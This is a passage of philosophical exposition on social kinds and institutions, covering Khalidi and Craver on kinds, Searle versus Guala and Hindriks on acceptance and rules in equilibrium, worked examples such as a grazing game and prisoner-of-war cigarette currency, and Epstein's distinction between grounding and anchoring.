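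A researcher with only the original table could not have known which predictions would fail, because both links were strong. She would have needed to know why married people made wills. So a social category that supports good predictions under present conditions can still be a poor basis for predicting the effects of a reform.

### Decreed and discovered properties

The reform also makes it more reliable to predict that a surviving spouse will inherit when a married person dies without a will. But we can learn this from the statute without studying married couples. The property is *decreed*, meaning that members of the category have it because a rule gives it to them. A *discovered* property is one that members turn out to have although no rule requires it.

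Khalidi's invented law requiring permanent residents to swim 100 metres underwater decrees a property in this sense. His more realistic example is a clean criminal record. If a country admits only applicants with no criminal record, we discover nothing by finding that its new permanent residents have none. Living in a city, by contrast, is a discovered property. Khalidi cites Statistics Canada's finding that nearly all of the 1.8 million immigrants who arrived in the 1990s settled in one of the country's 27 census metropolitan areas. They may have gone there for jobs, or because relatives had already settled there.

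One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if the legislature repealed the rule. Without the swimming requirement, officials would admit people who cannot swim, and the link between residence and swimming would gradually weaken. The concentration in cities should stay about the same. The test is imperfect because rules can have indirect effects. If a country admits mainly people with job offers, and most employers are in cities, then repealing that condition might change where immigrants live even though the condition is not about cities.

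A decreed property can support very accurate predictions as long as officials enforce the rule, so predictive accuracy alone does not show that a category picks out a kind. Better evidence is whether the category supports predictions that don't follow from its own rules. Suppose we found that permanent residents rarely drown. This would be a discovery, because it doesn't follow from the law. But the explanation would probably be that permanent residents tend to be good swimmers, and the same would be true of citizens who swim well.

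### Signs that a category fails

The simplest sign of failure is that the predictions work only in the sample that suggested them. Suppose a researcher compares married and unmarried people in one town on 200 traits and takes a difference seriously if chance would produce one at least that large only 5% of the time. Even if marriage were unrelated to all of the traits, she should expect about ten differences to pass. One might be that married people prefer green front doors. To test whether that difference holds outside her sample, she has to look at other people, preferably in another town.

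Another warning sign is that nobody can find a mechanism or any other causal connection, though this is less conclusive because the causes may exist but not yet be identified. The philosopher Matthew Slater holds that a stable cluster of properties is enough for a kind, whatever makes it stable. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, finds this plausible for some psychiatric disorders. Researchers may be convinced that a disorder's symptoms belong together even if they don't know or agree on what causes it. Khalidi responds with an argument from the philosopher Olivier Lemeire that clustering may be enough for predicting but not for explaining. That division seems fair, though the law reform shows that relying on a correlation nobody understands is risky when conditions change.

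Sometimes the mechanism applies only to a narrower group. Suppose the high rate of wills among married people came from a mortgage lender rather than the old inheritance law. Of the 400 married people, 300 had a joint mortgage, and the lender urged its borrowers to name each other as heirs. Of these 300, 95% made wills, compared with 35% of the other 100, which gives the same total of 320. In a second town, where only one married person in ten has a joint mortgage, the same rates would mean that 41% of married people made wills instead of 80%. Marriage still predicts wills there to some extent, but joint borrowers are the better group to study for an explanation.

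A category can also fail because investigators drew its boundaries for their own convenience. Khalidi reports arguments that the main classification of minerals serves practical needs and does not aim to find real divisions. Similarly, a bank might classify all partners who together earn more than £60,000 as "established couples" because it offers them a certain loan. Couples just above the line will probably resemble couples just below it in everything except the offer. If moving the boundary to £55,000 would change none of the other predictions, the boundary reflects the bank's products more than any difference between couples.

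### Whether the theories admit too many kinds

The philosopher Samuli Pöyhönen objects that if any properties that causes hold together can make a kind, there may be a vast number of kinds. Khalidi traces the question back to the nineteenth century. John Stuart Mill thought that the members of a real kind share an inexhaustible number of properties, while Charles Sanders Peirce required only one shared property besides the one that defined them. Khalidi is willing to accept something close to Peirce's standard. He replies to the objection that properties with only one regular effect do not seem to be common, and that believing in many kinds is not unrealistic if the world contains many.

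It is more useful to treat a social category's support for prediction as a matter of degree, because categories with one or two regular effects are easy to find. People who own umbrellas tend to arrive at work drier than people who do not, but few sociologists would call umbrella owners a social kind. Knowing that someone is married helps us predict much more, including their budget, will, life expectancy and political views, which are not just one fact described in different ways. A researcher can compare the two categories in this way without deciding exactly how many properties a kind must have.

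### Whether interests decide what counts as a mechanism

Craver raises a more difficult objection in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*. He argues that convention partly determines which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. He thinks this influence cannot be eliminated. If he is right, Boyd's theory does not fully succeed in basing kinds on the world instead of on our choices.

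Whether marriage is one kind in two countries can depend on how a researcher describes the mechanisms behind it. Suppose couples in one country pool their money because of the tax system, and couples in the other do so because their families insist on it. If the researcher describes both mechanisms as "pressure on spouses to pool their money", they count as the same type, and marriage may be one kind. If she describes them as a statute and a family custom, marriage may be two kinds. It is also unclear whether the mechanism in the first country includes only the tax office or also the parliament that passed the law and the voters who elected it.

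Khalidi's general reply to such worries is that an interest can lead people to real divisions, since someone who wants to find out how the world is grouped may well succeed. He also suggests that the world may contain more divisions than anyone could name, so our interests determine which ones we notice without creating them. On this view, both descriptions of the two countries can be correct. The broad one supports the prediction that couples in both places will share budgets. The narrow one supports the prediction that a tax reform will change behaviour only in the first country. A researcher can choose which of these questions to study and still get the answer wrong.

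This reply does not restore a single correct way to count mechanisms, so Craver's point still holds to that extent. Replacing mechanisms with causal networks does not help either, since somebody still has to decide how much of a network belongs to one kind. Khalidi also admits that kinds, as he defines them, are only as objective as causation.

Brigandt goes further and argues that human aims, including practical, ethical and political aims as well as scientific ones, help determine a kind's boundaries. For example, biologists could count the Alabama sturgeon as a separate species or as one population of a larger species. Counting it separately led to its listing as critically endangered, and concern for conservation played a part in the debate. Khalidi disagrees with Brigandt's view and warns, in a passage Brigandt quotes, that aims other than knowledge can "sidetrack investigators from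 uncovering real causal patterns".

Each of them is right about a different step. Suppose some married couples in the town have separated but not divorced. A charity that helps people living alone has good reason to count them with the unmarried, while a court dealing with estates has good reason to count them as married. Neither boundary is a mistake, since each is useful for its own aim. But Khalidi's warning applies as soon as someone uses either boundary to make predictions. A ministry may count all couples who live together as married because it wants to pay them the same benefits, but it still has to find out how many of them share a budget.

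## How to explain what keeps an institution in existence

Banks, relatives and tax offices may keep spouses pooling their money, but only in a society that has marriage. This doesn't explain what keeps marriage itself in existence. Philosophers call marriage, money, property and public offices *institutions*, and there are two leading explanations of why institutions last. According to *collective acceptance* theories, an institution exists because a group collectively recognizes that certain things or people have a status, such as being money or being president. According to the theory of *rules in equilibrium*, an institution is a set of rules that people have reason to follow as long as others follow them. The two explanations often agree, since people usually act in line with what they accept, but the explanations disagree when people accept one thing and do another.

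### Searle's theory of status

Searle starts with two kinds of rule. A *regulative rule* has the form "if X, do Y" and governs something people could do anyway. For example, people could drive without the rule "If you are in Britain, drive on the left." A *constitutive rule* has the form "X counts as Y in context C" and, according to Searle, makes something new possible. In football, putting the ball in the net counts as scoring a goal. Without the game, people could still kick a ball into a net, but they couldn't score a goal.

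Y stands for what Searle calls a *status function*, a status that allows a thing or person to do what physical features alone would not. A hammer drives nails because it is hard and heavy, but a ten-dollar note buys groceries because people recognise notes of its type as money. Searle also describes a wall that was once high enough to keep people out but has decayed until anyone could cross it. What is left still works as a boundary because people go on giving it that status.

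A status brings *deontic powers*, which are rights, duties, permissions and the like. If a field is mine, I may use it and you need my permission. Searle tests whether a fact is institutional by asking whether it implies such powers. He holds that people who recognise these powers have reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. A borrower who would rather keep the money still has a reason to repay it.

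### What counts as acceptance

The philosopher Raimo Tuomela gives a more demanding account of acceptance in *Collective acceptance, social institutions, and social reality*. On his account, members of a group accept something when they come to share a certain attitude, which may be a kind of intention or belief. In standard cases they hold it in the "we-mode", that is, as members of the group and for the group, and they are collectively committed to what they have accepted. One of Tuomela's examples is medieval Finland, where squirrel pelts were money. To accept pelts as money in the we-mode, traders had to regard them as *our* money and be committed as a group to treating them that way. It would not have been enough for each trader to expect the others to take pelts.

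This is hard to apply to institutions that some of their members reject. Guala (2015), in *The Normativity of Institutions*, gives the example of apartheid in South Africa. The system required black people to live in separate townships and use separate public transport, and informal conventions supported the formal rules. Nelson Mandela recalled that the firm where he worked expected its black lawyers not to use the same teacups as the white employees. Black people who conformed out of fear of punishment had not agreed to these rules and conventions.

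Guala grants that white South Africans may have agreed among themselves to enforce apartheid. Tuomela's definition requires acceptance only by some members of a group, so it might cover this case. But this agreement would not by itself explain why black people conformed, whereas fear of punishment would.

Searle's later view explains apartheid better. By 2010 he required only collective *recognition*, so people could recognise an institution and act within it while thinking it bad. He also granted that some forms of recognition consist only of each person's attitudes together with beliefs about what others believe. This answers most of the objection but brings his theory closer to its rival, which explains institutions by what each person expects others to do.

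### The grazing game

The rival theory combines the older ideas that institutions are rules and that they are stable patterns of behaviour. In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks explain the theory with an invented story about two herding peoples. The Nuer graze their cattle north of a river and the Dinka graze theirs south of it, because cows are difficult to move across. The river eventually dries up, and both peoples can then reach all of the land.

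For each patch of land, each people must decide whether to graze. If both graze, they fight and each gets 0. If only one grazes, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If neither grazes, each gets 1, since they avoid a fight but miss the chance to feed their cattle. In the table, the first number in each cell is what the Nuer get and the second is what the Dinka get.

| | Dinka graze | Dinka do not graze |
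|---|---|---|
| **Nuer graze** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Nuer do not graze** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. If the Nuer graze and the Dinka stay away, the Dinka would drop from 1 to 0 by moving in, and the Nuer would drop from 2 to 1 by leaving. This is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. But each group prefers the equilibrium in which it grazes, and nothing in the table determines which of them should give way.

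Suppose each people privately tosses its own coin and grazes if the coin lands heads. The four outcomes are equally likely, so on average the Nuer get:

(0 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1

The Dinka also get 1. Both do no better than if they had agreed never to graze the land, and they fight a quarter of the time.

Now suppose somebody tosses a single coin in public. Heads means the Nuer graze and tails means the Dinka do. If both follow the coin, they never fight and never waste the grass, so each gets 2 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 1.5. Neither has a reason to ignore the coin. When it lands heads, the Nuer get 2 by grazing and would get 1 by staying away, while the Dinka get 1 by staying away and would get 0 by grazing.

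The old riverbed can do the same job as the public coin. The Nuer graze land that lies north of it and leave land that lies south, and the Dinka do the opposite. If half of the contested patches lie on each side, the averages are:

| | Dinka always graze | Dinka never graze | Dinka graze only in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuer always graze** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| **Nuer never graze** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 |
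| **Nuer graze only in the north** | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

For example, if the Nuer graze only in the north and the Dinka never graze, the Nuer get 2 on northern land and 1 on southern land, an average of 1.5, while the Dinka get 1 on both. When both treat the riverbed as the border, each averages 1.5, and either people would drop to 1 if it alone switched to always grazing or never grazing. The arrangement is therefore a *correlated equilibrium*, a stable pattern in which each side bases what it does on a shared signal and neither gains by deviating alone.

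The mathematics does not explain why the two peoples use the riverbed, since a rule that gave the Nuer the sunny days and the Dinka the cloudy ones could also be stable. Guala and Hindriks follow the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher David Lewis in appealing to *salience*, meaning that one option stands out. The riverbed stands out because each people has always grazed on its own side. To find out which signals stand out to a group, we have to study its history and psychology.

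The game shows how an institution can be both a set of rules and an equilibrium. An observer would see a regular pattern in where the cattle graze. A Nuer herder follows a rule, "graze if the land lies north, otherwise don't", and he has reason to follow it as long as the Dinka follow theirs.

### Which equilibria are institutions

Many equilibria are not institutions. In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala discuss a butterfly, *Pararge aegeria*, whose males occupy patches of sunlight on the woodland floor. When a second male enters an occupied patch, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. The butterflies' behaviour depends on who arrived first, so they play a correlated equilibrium, but nobody would say they own property.

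Hindriks and Guala therefore add conditions. People must face a coordination problem with more than one equilibrium and solve it by correlating what they do. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Both hunting hares is an equilibrium, but it is not an institution because neither hunter has to think about the other. The people must also be able to represent the equilibrium in symbols. Unlike butterflies, which can use only one signal, people can state a rule, compare it with another and switch.

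The last condition is a concession to acceptance theories, since it makes mental representation necessary for an institution. But people only have to represent a rule about what to do, and they need not think of anything as having a status.

### Whether the word "property" does any work

If the riverbed arrangement is already an institution, it seems that people can have institutions without constitutive rules. Guala and Hindriks argue that constitutive rules are really regulative rules with an extra word in the middle. They take the rule that only the Nuer graze land north of the river and split it in two:

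1. **Base rule:** If a piece of land lies north of the river, it is Nuer property.
2. **Status rule:** If a piece of land is Nuer property, only the Nuer graze it.

The base rule gives the conditions for having the status, and the status rule states what follows from having it. Together they form a constitutive rule like Searle's: land north of the river counts as Nuer property. Guala and Hindriks write "property*" to show that the term means much less than the ordinary word.

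We can also reverse the process. If we remove the word "property" and join the two rules, we get back the rule that only the Nuer graze land north of the river, and everyone's cattle graze where they did before. Hindriks and Guala support this with two standards for definitions from the logician Nuel Belnap. We should be able to replace a defined word with words we already understand, and the definition should not let us derive anything new except statements that contain the word. "Property" in the story meets both standards.

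On this view, we have such words because they save effort. Few people would bother to name the institution of driving on the left, since one rule describes it completely. Real property is different because owners can plough their land, rent it out or sell it. Suppose there are three ways to acquire land and ten things an owner may do with it. Without the word "property", we would need thirty rules to link each of the three to each of the ten, but with it we need only three base rules and ten status rules. Such words also make it easy to say what different societies have in common. One may use shells as money and another coins, so their base rules differ, but they share the status rule that money is a medium of exchange.

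Searle could reply that speech can bring an institution into existence. Guala and Hindriks consider a version of the story in which there was never a river. The elders of the two peoples meet on the plain, haggle, and declare that the Nuer will graze north of the meeting point and the Dinka south of it. If the herders obey, the declaration has created a new pattern of behaviour, but Guala and Hindriks say it did so by making one equilibrium stand out, as a public coin toss would. In 1967 Sweden changed which side of the road people drive on, and Guala attributes this kind of change to an announcement backed by credible sanctions.

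The argument shows that people can have the arrangement in the story without a word for it. Hindriks had concluded in earlier work that the difference between the two kinds of rule is linguistic, although he thought constitutive rules reveal an underlying reality. The argument may not apply to actual property, since a rule about who grazes where might leave out something that matters about owning land.

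### Searle's reply

Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, argues that it doesn't. He is replying to a version of the argument in which the signal is who occupied the land first. Each person's strategy is to use the land if he was there first and otherwise to leave it alone. Searle objects that an owner has a right to use his land but doesn't have to use it, and may let it grow wild.

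When Hindriks and Guala sum up the two strategies in a single rule, they say that the first occupier "has the right to its exclusive use". Searle points out that the strategies themselves mention no rights. He thinks the summary had to add one, because regulative rules only govern behaviour that already exists, while constitutive rules create statuses and the obligations that go with them.

He also contrasts driving with promising. Leaving the law aside, someone drives on the right because everyone else does, but someone who has promised to repay a loan is obliged to do so even if most people break their promises. He adds that property is often distributed very unjustly, so it is hard to believe that everyone benefits from respecting it.

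The point about injustice is weaker than the others, because an equilibrium does not have to be good for everyone. It only requires that nobody can gain by deviating alone, and a landless person who occupies a rich man's field alone will probably face the police. The objection about rights is more serious. Guala and Hindriks themselves accept that land can belong to the Nuer even if the Nuer never graze it, so the simple rule cannot be a full account of ownership.

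### Representing obligations as costs

In *Understanding institutions* (2015), Hindriks and Guala answer Searle and five other critics. They say they are not committed to saving the common-sense notion of an institution. They see continuity between simple rules of precedence and complex institutions such as property and money. They hold that a theory of institutions should be compatible with different theories of what makes an obligation binding, and that it should specify the social and psychological mechanisms that allow people to override selfish desires.

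They represent an obligation as a penalty for breaking a rule, and a permission as the absence of a prohibition. This deals with Searle's idle landowner. If the land is Nuer property, the Dinka incur a penalty for grazing it, while the Nuer incur none whether they graze it or leave it alone.

Lowering the payoff of an action can also create equilibria that no signal could. Suppose two traders can each be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each gets 2. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the honest trader gets 0. Each trader does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so a signal such as a public coin toss or a riverbed would not give either of them a reason to be honest.

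Now suppose there is a norm against cheating an honest trader, and anyone who breaks it loses δ (delta). The cheat's payoff falls from 3 to 3 − δ. If δ is at least 1, cheating an honest trader yields no more than the 2 from being honest, and mutual honesty becomes an equilibrium. Mutual cheating is still an equilibrium, so the traders now have a coordination problem and need some way to settle on honesty.

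People may be deterred from breaking a rule by an outside penalty or by their own feelings. Guala says that the cost of dropping litter in Singapore is the 300-dollar fine multiplied by the probability of being fined, so a one-in-ten chance makes it 30 dollars. Someone who has internalised the norm is deterred by guilt. When we tell a driver that he ought to slow down, we may mean that he will get a fine, that we will be angry, or that he will feel terrible if he hurts someone. Guala sees no need to decide which of these is the true source of obligation, and thinks there are probably several.

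In a review of Guala's book *Understanding Institutions*, Risjord objects that this isn't as neutral as it looks. Guala takes the question about obligation to be whether people should follow a rule at all. Risjord thinks the relevant question is what "must" means in a rule, and that the model reduces this meaning to a calculation of costs.

An example supports him. One driver pays £50 to leave her car in a car park, and another leaves his on a street where parking is forbidden and pays a £50 fine. Both pay the same, but only the second driver did something he was not allowed to do. Guala could add the neighbours' anger to the second driver's costs. But the neighbours are angry because they think he broke a rule, so explaining this cost requires the very idea that costs were supposed to replace. The model of costs may therefore explain why people comply with a rule without explaining what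 they mean by "ought". To explain why an institution lasts, we mainly need to know why people comply.

### Whether equilibria need acceptance

Guala later argued in his book that acceptance theories make institutions unreal and people infallible about them, because on these theories something is money only if people represent it as money. In *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?*, Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae (2018) defend Searle against this argument. They say that a society only has to accept certain notes as *its* currency. Its members may have a crude or mistaken idea of money in general, perhaps only that it buys things, and economists can still discover what money is. They add that some kinds of people change in response to how others classify them, and that Guala treats some of these kinds as real even though they also depend on representations.

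They also argue that Guala's theory itself relies on acceptance. A traffic light can coordinate people only after they have given red the meaning "stop", since its physical properties don't give it that meaning. If every signal must be given its meaning this way, then each equilibrium depends on an earlier act of acceptance, and the theory of rules in equilibrium presupposes Searle's.

This is not true of signals in general, though it may be right about traffic lights. The butterflies respond to who arrived first without giving that fact any status. The herders can use the riverbed in the same way if they know where it lies and expect the others to stay on their own side. As Risjord explains Guala's view, a herder needs only a belief such as "we are south of the river, so we may graze our cattle here". He does not need the idea of a border, and any idea he has of one may be largely false.

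For Mäkelä and colleagues, acceptance requires more than regular behavior but less than knowing the correct theory of money. People who use paper to buy things must be able to represent it as having that function, but they need not do so consciously. Searle places this kind of acceptance in the unconscious "background" of thought. On Mäkelä and colleagues' reading, people's shared beliefs that others will take paper in exchange for goods are an example of it.

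But Guala also thinks that such beliefs sustain money, and Hindriks and Guala are willing to call preferences, expectations and common knowledge a kind of collective acceptance. The theories then make different predictions only if acceptance also involves a commitment, or the recognition of a status that is separate from what people expect others to do.

### Cigarettes in a prisoner-of-war camp

The economist R. A. Radford spent part of the Second World War as a prisoner in Italy and Germany. In *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (1945), he described how prisoners traded the food and cigarettes they received, many of them in Red Cross parcels. Cigarettes became the usual means of payment, and prisoners quoted prices in them.

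The theory of rules in equilibrium explains this well. A prisoner who doesn't smoke will sell his jam for cigarettes if he expects somebody else to accept them in exchange for bread. Soap or chocolate might have been the currency instead, so the prisoners had a coordination problem with several solutions. Smokers would want some cigarettes even if nobody used them as currency, so the non-smokers are better evidence that expectations about other traders kept the currency going.

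Suppose every prisoner sincerely says that only pounds sterling are money and that cigarettes are just something to swap, but they all go on pricing everything in cigarettes. The theory of rules in equilibrium implies that the cigarette currency exists and that the prisoners have misdescribed it. Tuomela's theory seems to imply that it doesn't exist, since the prisoners have not committed themselves as a group to anything. It is hard to believe that there is no currency if an economist can use the supply of cigarettes to predict the price of bread.

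Searle's defenders can say that the prisoners tacitly accept cigarettes as money, whatever they say aloud. But if the only evidence of this acceptance is that the prisoners trade in cigarettes, the acceptance cannot also explain why they do. It would help to know whether prisoners think a man does wrong by refusing cigarettes for his bread, or whether they just look for another seller. If they just look for another seller, it is unclear what rights or duties the currency involves, and Searle's test of an institution is whether it involves such powers.

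Radford's camp also had paper money, called Bully Marks, which the camp's shop and restaurant issued and backed with food. At first a note was worth one cigarette, and prisoners used both freely. Then supplies of food and cigarettes fell by half, and prisoners became unwilling to exchange scarce goods for paper. The notes lost value until nobody would take them outside the restaurant.

The conditions for being a genuine Bully Mark had not changed, and the prisoners could all have agreed on which notes met them. If accepting those conditions were enough, the notes should have remained a general currency. An acceptance theorist can say that the prisoners withdrew their acceptance, but the shortage and their changed expectations explain why and when they did. Acceptance theory does better with the restaurant, which kept taking the notes. The natural explanation is that it had issued them and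 owed their holders something. Guala and Hindriks could represent this debt as a cost of refusing the notes, but they would still have to explain why refusing its own notes cost the restaurant more than refusing someone else's.

### An office that people fill by appointment

Acceptance theory should work best for offices, where a formal act gives somebody powers immediately. Suppose a town council appoints its treasurer by majority vote, and only the treasurer may sign payments. The council appoints Anna, but the staff dislike her and take instructions from Ben, the former deputy, and the bank pays whatever he signs.

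For Searle, Anna is the treasurer as long as people recognise that whoever the council chose holds the office, even though others are ignoring her powers. On the theory of rules in equilibrium, the answer depends on people's strategies, which can cover situations that have not yet arisen. The bank currently honours Ben's signature, which suggests that he holds the office. But if Anna complained to a court, the judge might cancel Ben's payments and the bank might stop honouring his signature. In that case people's strategies still favour Anna, and what the staff do from day to day is a poor guide to the institution.

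If the court and the bank would ignore her too, Anna is treasurer only on paper. Hindriks and Guala mention a French law of 1799 that banned women from wearing trousers. Nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time, but it was still in place in 2010, when ministers proposed to repeal it. They also discuss American highways with an official limit of 65 miles per hour where the police tolerate most drivers below about 75. Acceptance theory can explain how such rules remain official but not, on its own, why people follow some official rules and not others.

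A miscount causes a different problem. Suppose a clerk adds up the votes wrongly and announces that Carl has been elected treasurer, when he actually lost by one vote. Nobody notices, and for ten years Carl signs payments, the bank honours them and everyone calls him the treasurer. If people accept that winning the vote is what makes someone treasurer, Carl never was treasurer, just as a forged note is never money. Guala and Hindriks's base rule gives the same answer, even though everyone behaves exactly as they would if he had won.

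The difference between Carl and a real treasurer matters once somebody recounts the votes. A supplier who lost a contract may now ask a court to cancel everything Carl signed, although neither Carl nor his work has changed. An observer who had recorded only how people treated Carl would not have expected this. She would also have needed to know that they obeyed him because they thought he had won a vote. The theory of rules in equilibrium can allow for this by treating the vote as the signal on which people condition their behaviour, but it must then distinguish the vote from the announcement, which alone coordinated their behaviour for ten years. Acceptance theory explains more directly why the true count still matters, because the townspeople accepted a condition for holding the office, not Carl himself. Why that condition is a vote rather than the mayor's choice is a separate question,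 which Brian Epstein calls one of *anchoring*.

The court may still let Carl's payments stand, because too many people have relied on them. Acceptance theory does not predict that decision from the conditions for the office alone. A judge who asks what would happen to ten years of wages and contracts is considering the expectations that kept people cooperating with Carl.

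## How to separate the conditions for being money from what sets those conditions

A recount can show that Carl lost the vote for treasurer. To learn why the winner of a vote, rather than the mayor's favourite, becomes treasurer, we would have to look at the town's charter, its habits and what its people accept. In *The Ant Trap* (2015), the philosopher Brian Epstein argues that these are separate inquiries and that each concerns a different relation. *Grounding* links a social fact to the facts that make it hold. *Anchoring* links facts about a society to the conditions they set for social facts.

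### One banknote

Grounding explains a fact without causing it. Hawley (2016), in *Comments on Brian Epstein’s The Ant Trap*, describes a rabbit hopping into the shrubbery. A predator may have caused the hop. But the rabbit also went into the shrubbery in virtue of all its parts moving there together, which was not an earlier event that triggered the hop. The *full* grounds of a fact are enough to explain it in this way, and a *partial* ground is one of several facts that together are enough.

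Hawley and Epstein discuss a single dollar bill, which they call Billy. Billy is a dollar because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it. Hasbro also prints notes, for the board game Monopoly, but those are not dollars. Billy's own history doesn't explain why the Bureau's printing makes something a dollar and Hasbro's doesn't. On Searle's theory, this is because Americans collectively accept the Bureau's notes as dollars. That collective acceptance anchors the conditions for being a dollar, and it is the same for every note.

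*Frame principle* is Epstein's name for a principle that states what grounds social facts of a certain type. The frame principle for dollars would be:

> For any object, the fact that it is a bill issued by the Bureau grounds the fact that it is a dollar.

A frame principle gives the reason why something has a status, so this one means more than that all the Bureau's bills are dollars. Suppose every note in a shop's till happens to be a dollar. Being in the till would then be a reliable sign that a note is a dollar, but it wouldn't be the reason the note is one.

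Epstein uses Searle's account of money only because readers know it. In *Replies to Hawley, Mikkola, and Hindriks* (2019), he says he does not accept it and that collective acceptance is not an adequate theory of anchoring.

### Three questions for a judge

The difference is easier to see in law than in money. Epstein (2019), in *Anchoring versus Grounding*, imagines a judge deciding whether Ratko Mladic, the Bosnian Serb general, is a war criminal for ordering the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995. His lawyers might argue that he never gave the order, or that there was no war at the time. They might also dispute the conditions for being a war criminal, for example by claiming that a soldier who follows orders commits no war crime. To assess that claim, the judge has to ask what sets those conditions.

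| Question | Billy | Mladic |
|---|---|---|
| Does it, or he, meet the conditions? | Depends on whether the Bureau issued it | Depends on whether he ordered the massacre |
| What are the conditions? | Issue by the Bureau | Certain acts connected with armed conflict |
| What makes those the conditions? | Collective acceptance, on Searle's theory | Treaties, statutes, past judgments and customs |

Facts about grounds answer the first question, a frame principle answers the second, and anchors answer the third. A judge cannot answer the third just by reading a statute, because legislators are only some of the people who shape legal categories. Epstein thinks it is probably false that only acts committed in war can be war crimes, although the claim sounds like a truism. He thinks finding out would take research into how states and courts have behaved.

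Anchors also differ from the causes of an institution. In his 2025 survey, *Social Ontology*, Epstein finds this difference in Samuel von Pufendorf's 1672 account of property. Pufendorf held that God gave people dominion over the earth, but that only an agreement, which may be tacit, divides it among owners. God's grant and the agreement anchor ownership, while the usefulness of such agreements is a cause, because it leads people to make them. When nations started using warships, for instance, they started making pacts about who controlled parts of the sea. Because agreements differ, so do the conditions for owning something. In some societies, a person who captures an animal on someone else's land owns it, and in others the landowner does.

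### Which question a theory answers

Epstein uses the distinction to separate two traditions that look like rivals. Individualists such as John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper held that facts about individual people make up social facts, which is a claim about grounds. Hume, Searle and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked how people set up social categories, which is a question about anchors. Someone can be an individualist about anchors without being one about grounds, or the reverse. Searle traces the rule about dollars to people's attitudes, but under that rule Billy is a dollar because of where it was printed, which is not just a fact about individuals.

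Suppose the first person to occupy a piece of empty land owns it. Hume and Searle can both accept that first occupation grounds ownership, but they disagree about what sets this condition. Epstein (2014), in *How Many Kinds of Glue Hold the Social World Together?*, explains that for Hume, people's shared beliefs about what benefits them all set it, while for Searle collective acceptance does. We could not settle their dispute by consulting a land registry, because they agree about who owns what.

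Theories of race are easier to confuse. Katharine Jenkins argues that belonging to a racial category consists in being subject to certain constraints and entitlements. Mallon describes the mechanisms that give racial categories their characteristics and keep them stable. In his survey, Epstein reads Jenkins as mainly describing the conditions for membership and Mallon as mainly explaining how the categories come about, so both could be right.

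Epstein also recasts Khalidi's two questions about mind-dependence. The first is whether the anchors of a kind include attitudes towards that kind, and the second is whether the conditions for membership do. He thinks Khalidi overlooked a fourth class, for which the answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. His example is a gift economy whose participants have no attitudes towards gift economies, although nothing can be a gift unless the participant has an attitude towards it. But "gift" and "gift economy" are different kinds. Anyone who regards a thing as a gift already has the idea of a gift, so the example does not belong to the fourth class unless we interpret the second question more loosely than Khalidi did.

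### Disagreements about money that disappear

The same confusion makes acceptance theories and the theory of rules in equilibrium seem further apart than they are. An equilibrium theorist can say, like Searle, that the banknote that slipped behind the press is money because the Bureau issued it, even though nobody has ever expected to trade it. On the equilibrium theory, expectations about trade make things money, but they can do this by anchoring the rule that the Bureau's notes are money, without grounding the status of each note. The equilibrium theorist and Searle still disagree about why it matters that the Bureau issued the note.

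The collapse of the Bully Marks in Radford's camp is similar. A theorist who insists that nothing about the notes had changed is talking about what grounds a note's being a genuine Bully Mark. One who insists that everything had changed is talking about whatever anchored the rule that genuine Bully Marks were a general currency.

The case of the imagined prisoners who price everything in cigarettes but insist that only sterling is money is different. The two theories give different accounts of what anchors a currency, so they disagree about whether the cigarettes are one. Separating the questions doesn't resolve that dispute, but it shows that more facts about the cigarettes wouldn't help.

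### A war criminal before the law of war

Several critics accept that the questions are different but deny that answering them requires two relations. They think anchors are further grounds, a view Epstein calls *conjunctivism*. On this view, Billy is a dollar because the Bureau issued it and Americans accept the Bureau's notes as dollars.

Epstein's main argument against this starts with people who lived without our practices. Genghis Khan died in the thirteenth century, long before the Geneva Conventions. Epstein says that he ordered the slaughter of over a million people in Nishapur alone, and that this makes him a war criminal. To apply the category to him, we look at what he did and not at whether anyone in his time had a law of war. (Whether it is fair to blame people by standards they never had is a separate moral question.)

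The example does not yet refute conjunctivism, because the grounds of a fact can lie at another time. A mark in the mud is a footprint today partly in virtue of the fact that a foot pressed there earlier. A conjunctivist could say that twentieth-century treaties are likewise part of what makes Genghis Khan a war criminal. So Epstein considers possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. In one of them, history ends in the year 1500, and Genghis Khan has a brother, Chuck, who never existed in our world and who commits similar atrocities. Epstein's argument then has four steps:

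1. Treaties, customs and judgments in our world help explain why Chuck is a war criminal.
2. Chuck is a war criminal in a world that never contains these anchors or any substitute for them.
3. The fact that Chuck is a war criminal is a fact about his own world only.
4. The full grounds of such a fact all lie in that same world.

Our treaties therefore help explain a fact about Chuck without being among its grounds, so there must be a second kind of explanation. Epstein's critics reject different steps of this argument.

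### Hawley's and Mikkola's objections

Hawley doubts the second step. She points out that many historians consider it anachronistic to ask whether the emperor Caligula was a war criminal, unless the question is whether he broke the laws that governed warfare in his time. She also thinks it makes perfect sense to say that Billy will no longer be a dollar once humanity has died out, although the paper and its history will be the same. We can describe another time using either our present anchors or the anchors of that time, but she does not think this shows that anchoring and grounding are different relations.

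Epstein agrees that we can do both. But conjunctivists say that anchors are among the grounds of every social fact, so he needs only one clear counterexample. He also allows that some categories have narrower conditions. Insider trading became a legal category in 1934 and did not apply to earlier trades, so someone who used inside information in 1933 was not an insider trader. He could treat Billy similarly by saying that a bill is a dollar only while a currency system is operating. The system's existence would then be one of the grounds, whatever anchors the condition.

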